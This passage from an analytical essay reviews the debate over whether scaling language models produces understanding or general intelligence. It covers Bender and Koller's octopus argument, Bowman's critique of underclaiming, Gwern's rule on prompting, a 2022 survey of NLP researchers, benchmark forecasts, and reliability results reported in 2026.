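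The advocates' argument is weakest where it moves from past growth to general intelligence. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2 but objected that the usual argument relied entirely on that one upgrade. Even if a perfect text predictor would have to be intelligent, advocates still need a reason to think that an affordable increase in size would get close enough. Cross-entropy loss has a floor, because text is never completely predictable. The post describes a scenario in which most of the abilities people associate with AGI appear only in the last tiny bit of loss above that floor, where researchers could hardly tell an improvement from sampling noise. Models could then follow the predicted loss curve for a very long time without gaining those abilities.

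Advocates answered with the track record that Alexander had cited against Marcus. That record is evidence, but it covers only a few generations of models, and their training methods changed along with their size.

### The argument from form

The sceptics' case also has three parts:

1. Language models learn only from the form of text.
2. Their errors show that they have no model of the world.
3. Fluent success is therefore poor evidence of understanding, or of progress towards general intelligence.

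The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument about form in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intention behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, which is outside language. Text contains many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller concluded that training a model only on text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

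They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in response to similar messages, but it could not build a catapult from the instructions. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Its earlier replies had seemed meaningful only because A read meaning into them.

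Bender and Koller prompted a version of GPT-2 with the plea about the bear. One continuation began with "Take one stick and punch the bear", followed by advice to run to the store. In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its slogan by calling language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch words together according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning.

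One objection is to how meaning is defined. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite researchers who hold that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. On that view, much of the meaning of "aunt" lies in its connections to "sister", "parent" and "child", which a model could learn from text. Sceptics can reply that such connections are not enough for some words. Mitchell and Krakauer give the sceptics' example of "tickle", which people understand by connecting the word to a sensation.

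Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepted Bender and Koller's argument under some definitions of meaning but denied that it predicts how well a model will perform. Suppose a translation system interprets each sentence using a detailed internal model of the world that it built entirely from text. By Bender and Koller's definition, the system still works without meaning, however good its translations are. Bowman complained that other researchers cited the argument as if it were a finding about the performance of particular models.

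However, Bender and Koller did predict that any system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and got answers including seven, six and ten. They argued that this problem was beyond "any pure LM" and described arithmetic as a world outside language. The prediction failed the same year, when GPT-3 scored perfectly on two-digit addition.

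They argued that even a huge amount of text would not be enough, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a system that learns a general method doesn't need to memorise every case, and GPT-3 had apparently not memorised most of its three-digit sums.

Bender and Koller also described a result that would seem to count against them: a system that learned from separate texts in two languages and translated as well as one trained on translated pairs. GPT-3 matched the best pair-trained systems they could have had in mind for German to English, but it had seen translations in its prompts and very probably in its training text, so this was not a clean test. Bender and Koller added that such a result might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. If so, no translation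 score could refute their claim about meaning. Their argument therefore contains a claim about definitions, which test scores cannot refute, and a claim about performance, which GPT-3's arithmetic results weakened.

### What errors and successes reveal

Marcus and Davis collected failures on the premise that errors show the lack of a world model. Bowman adds two objections to that kind of evidence in his warning about "underclaiming", or making systems seem less capable than they are.

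Evidence of models' failures goes out of date as newer models improve. In 2017, researchers added distracting text to the passages in a reading test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the altered passages, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a limitation of current systems. Bowman also sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. A reader of that literature would compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones.

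The other objection is that researchers can choose questions that a model gets wrong. If a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can build a test from them, and the model will score zero. Bowman made a related criticism of the "stochastic parrots" paper, which claimed that "no actual language understanding" takes place and cited as evidence results from tests whose makers had used weaker models to filter the questions. Such filtering can lower scores by any amount, so a low score does not show that a model lacks understanding.

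Bowman also thought hype could do harm, and cited an exaggerated claim in 2018 that machine translation had reached human level. But he worried that critics would lose their influence. A company that sees a system working will have little reason to trust researchers who said the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about bias.

Sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that success on a test can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. In one example, the argument is that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the model must choose between saying that grand theft auto is a felony and saying that it is not. BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answer, and when they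 removed these clues, BERT's performance fell to about the level of guessing. This is shortcut learning, in which a system gets the right answers by using patterns unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure.

Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that very large models might find such patterns in any test, including patterns too subtle for people to notice. But if every success could be a shortcut, no score would count in a model's favour. Agüera y Arcas relied on this weakness when he defended LaMDA by appealing to falsifiability, since a critic who accepts no test as evidence is not making a factual claim about what the system can do. If understanding has to be testable, advocates must also accept the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on analogies in altered alphabets as evidence against it, at least for that kind of problem.

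Mitchell and Krakauer left open the possibility that language models understand in some way. In their account, human understanding consists of compact models of causes that need little data, as when Kepler's ellipses replaced Ptolemy's many circles. A language model might achieve the same results through an enormous number of correlations, and they asked whether those correlations should still be called shortcuts, or perhaps be recognised as a nonhuman kind of understanding. Much of the disagreement is about whether "understanding" describes what a system can do or how it does it.

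### Can a failure prove that a model lacks knowledge?

Gwern argued in a 2020 page on GPT-3 that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, which gave advocates a way to interpret failures. For Gwern, the question was "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works", because a model that has the knowledge may still fail if the prompt is unclear, the examples are too few or the settings are wrong.

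Decoding settings can greatly affect the results. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that greedy decoding can give a wrong answer every time, even when randomly sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always give the right one. Suppose the first word of an answer has a 55% chance of being "The" and a 45% chance of being "It". After "The", the probability is spread over many wrong answers, none with more than 10% overall. After "It", the right answer almost always follows. Greedy decoding picks "The" because it is the more probable first word, so the answer is always wrong. A program that samples many complete answers and keeps the most probable will choose the right one, which has an overall probability of about 45%.

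The rule is logically sound. One example is enough to show that some prompt works, and no finite number of failures can rule it out. But a single success proves knowledge only if luck is an unlikely explanation and the prompt doesn't supply the answer. A program that picks a random number from 1 to 20, for example, has a 40% chance of giving the sum of six and eight at least once in ten tries. And if a person who knows the answer picks the one good output from many bad ones, some of the knowledge comes from that person.

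Failures can also be good evidence of an inability without proving it. If 100 different, carefully written prompts all fail, and they are a fair sample of such prompts, probably no more than about 3% of all such prompts would work. For most purposes this is equivalent to an inability, since a user can't rely on a model if only one phrasing in a thousand works.

The joke explanations meet several of Gwern's conditions. PaLM's researchers wrote new jokes and used greedy decoding, and the model would not have produced the term "anti-joke" for the zebra riddle by luck. PaLM had therefore learned some connection between the riddle and that kind of humour. Success on one riddle doesn't show that it could explain other jokes.

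Advocates who apply this rule to GPT-3 can't treat its failure on the same riddle as proof that it lacked the knowledge, because another prompt might have worked. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that PaLM had gained an ability that GPT-3 lacked. Likewise, failures by smaller models don't establish that emergent abilities are absent in them. Anyone who holds that sampling can never prove absence has to restate emergence as a claim about particular prompts and scoring rules.

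*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) has since turned the question of whether any prompt works into a measurement. It generated many rewordings of each test question, kept those that had the same meaning, and estimated both how many questions a model could answer under at least some wording and how reliably it did so. Two models could each score 50% on an ordinary benchmark, one by answering every question correctly in half of its wordings and the other by answering half of the questions correctly in all of their wordings. By Gwern's rule the first has twice as much knowledge, although a user might well prefer the second.

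### How language researchers divided in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, from May to June 2022. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main publications in the previous three years. They were about 5% of everyone eligible. The table shows how many of those who took a side agreed with each statement.

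| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Some model with access to images or other data could do so | 67% |
| Text-only tests can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% |
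| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% |

The 51% who agreed were judging what could happen in principle, not GPT-3 or PaLM, and Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. A rough correction to match the membership would bring agreement closer to 46%, so the survey can't show which side had the majority.

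Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see recent work as progress towards AGI. But the correlation was only 0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and many people accepted one of these views while rejecting the other.

Few researchers accepted the strong form of the argument from scale, that existing methods only needed to be bigger. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to endorse it, but only 17% did, the largest such gap in the survey. Public debate had apparently led researchers to overestimate how many of their colleagues held this view.

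### A forecast that progress outran

Forecasts test the two sides better than opinions do, because the outcome can prove either side wrong. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group started a contest with prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the results for 30 June 2022. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH (a set of problems from mathematics competitions), tested language models.

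| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |

The best score on MATH had been 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video test and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately distorted images.

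Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of their error on MMLU but does not explain their error on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid a respected forecasting group, with no such limits, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. The error on MATH looked worse because Google published the 50.3% MATH score on the day the Hypermind forecasts came due.

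Google got that score with Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text. According to Google's paper, the largest PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH without this training, below the forecast of 12.7%. Minerva scored 33.6%, and a vote among many sampled solutions raised this to 50.3%. The forecast was too low because the forecasters did not anticipate how much specialised training, written steps and voting would add. MMLU is better evidence for the argument from scale, since DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored almost 68% in March 2022 with ordinary few-shot prompts, after training on far more text than earlier models.

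Later forecasts were better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared his own predictions for June 2023 with the results, which fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, and an outcome of 40.7%, but the median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters had seen a few years of rapid gains and could extend the trend, which forecasters in 2021 had little reason to do.

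### The predictions and the later record

Hofstadter, an unusually committed sceptic who had tested GPT-3 with nonsense questions, publicly changed his mind in a podcast interview in the summer of 2023. He said he had long expected human-level AI to be centuries away, and that recent systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He had not thought that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He now feared that AI would soon eclipse people. His change of mind about what the approach could achieve doesn't establish that the systems understood anything.

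The strongest later evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed later that autumn.

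Copying and shortcuts are poor explanations for results like these, because nobody had published the answers and a proof checker rejects any argument with a gap, however fluent. So claims that systems built on text prediction could never do this kind of reasoning were wrong.

Narrower claims by sceptics remain untested. Mitchell and Krakauer quote a 2022 essay by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Developers now also train the leading systems on images and use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, and the systems run code and use proof checkers. Marcus had expected human-level AI to manipulate symbols explicitly, as a proof checker does. The use of proof checkers gives his view some support, although the model has to find the proof and the checker only verifies it.

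The same changes weaken the claim that scale alone would be enough. Developers did use vastly more computing power, which almost certainly mattered. But nobody has solved a major open problem in mathematics by enlarging GPT-3 without changing anything else. The 17% of researchers who expected existing techniques to suffice may have been right about how far the field would go, but its progress does not prove that those techniques were enough.

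The proofs also don't settle whether the systems understand language in Bender and Koller's sense, since a proof doesn't have to refer to anything in the physical world. They are more directly relevant to general intelligence, where the difficulty is that the systems' abilities are still so uneven.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this unevenness in *Humanity's First Exam*. They argue that most benchmarks test a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do at least some of the time, and hide its floor, the easy things it can do every time. They collected leading models' mistakes from social media, much as earlier sceptics had collected failures, and then wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

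The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those models averaged 85.8%, and weaker models' scores fell much further. When they required only one success in a group, all five scored 100%. By Gwern's rule, these models had the knowledge for every group, but a user could not count on them to answer correctly each time.

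Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try succeeds four times in a row only 89% of the time. Each question also grew out of a seed question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores probably understate reliability on everyday tasks.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. GPT-3 and PaLM could not process images, so most of these errors have little bearing on the old dispute over what a model can learn from text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models had improved significantly on the questions in the previous six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.
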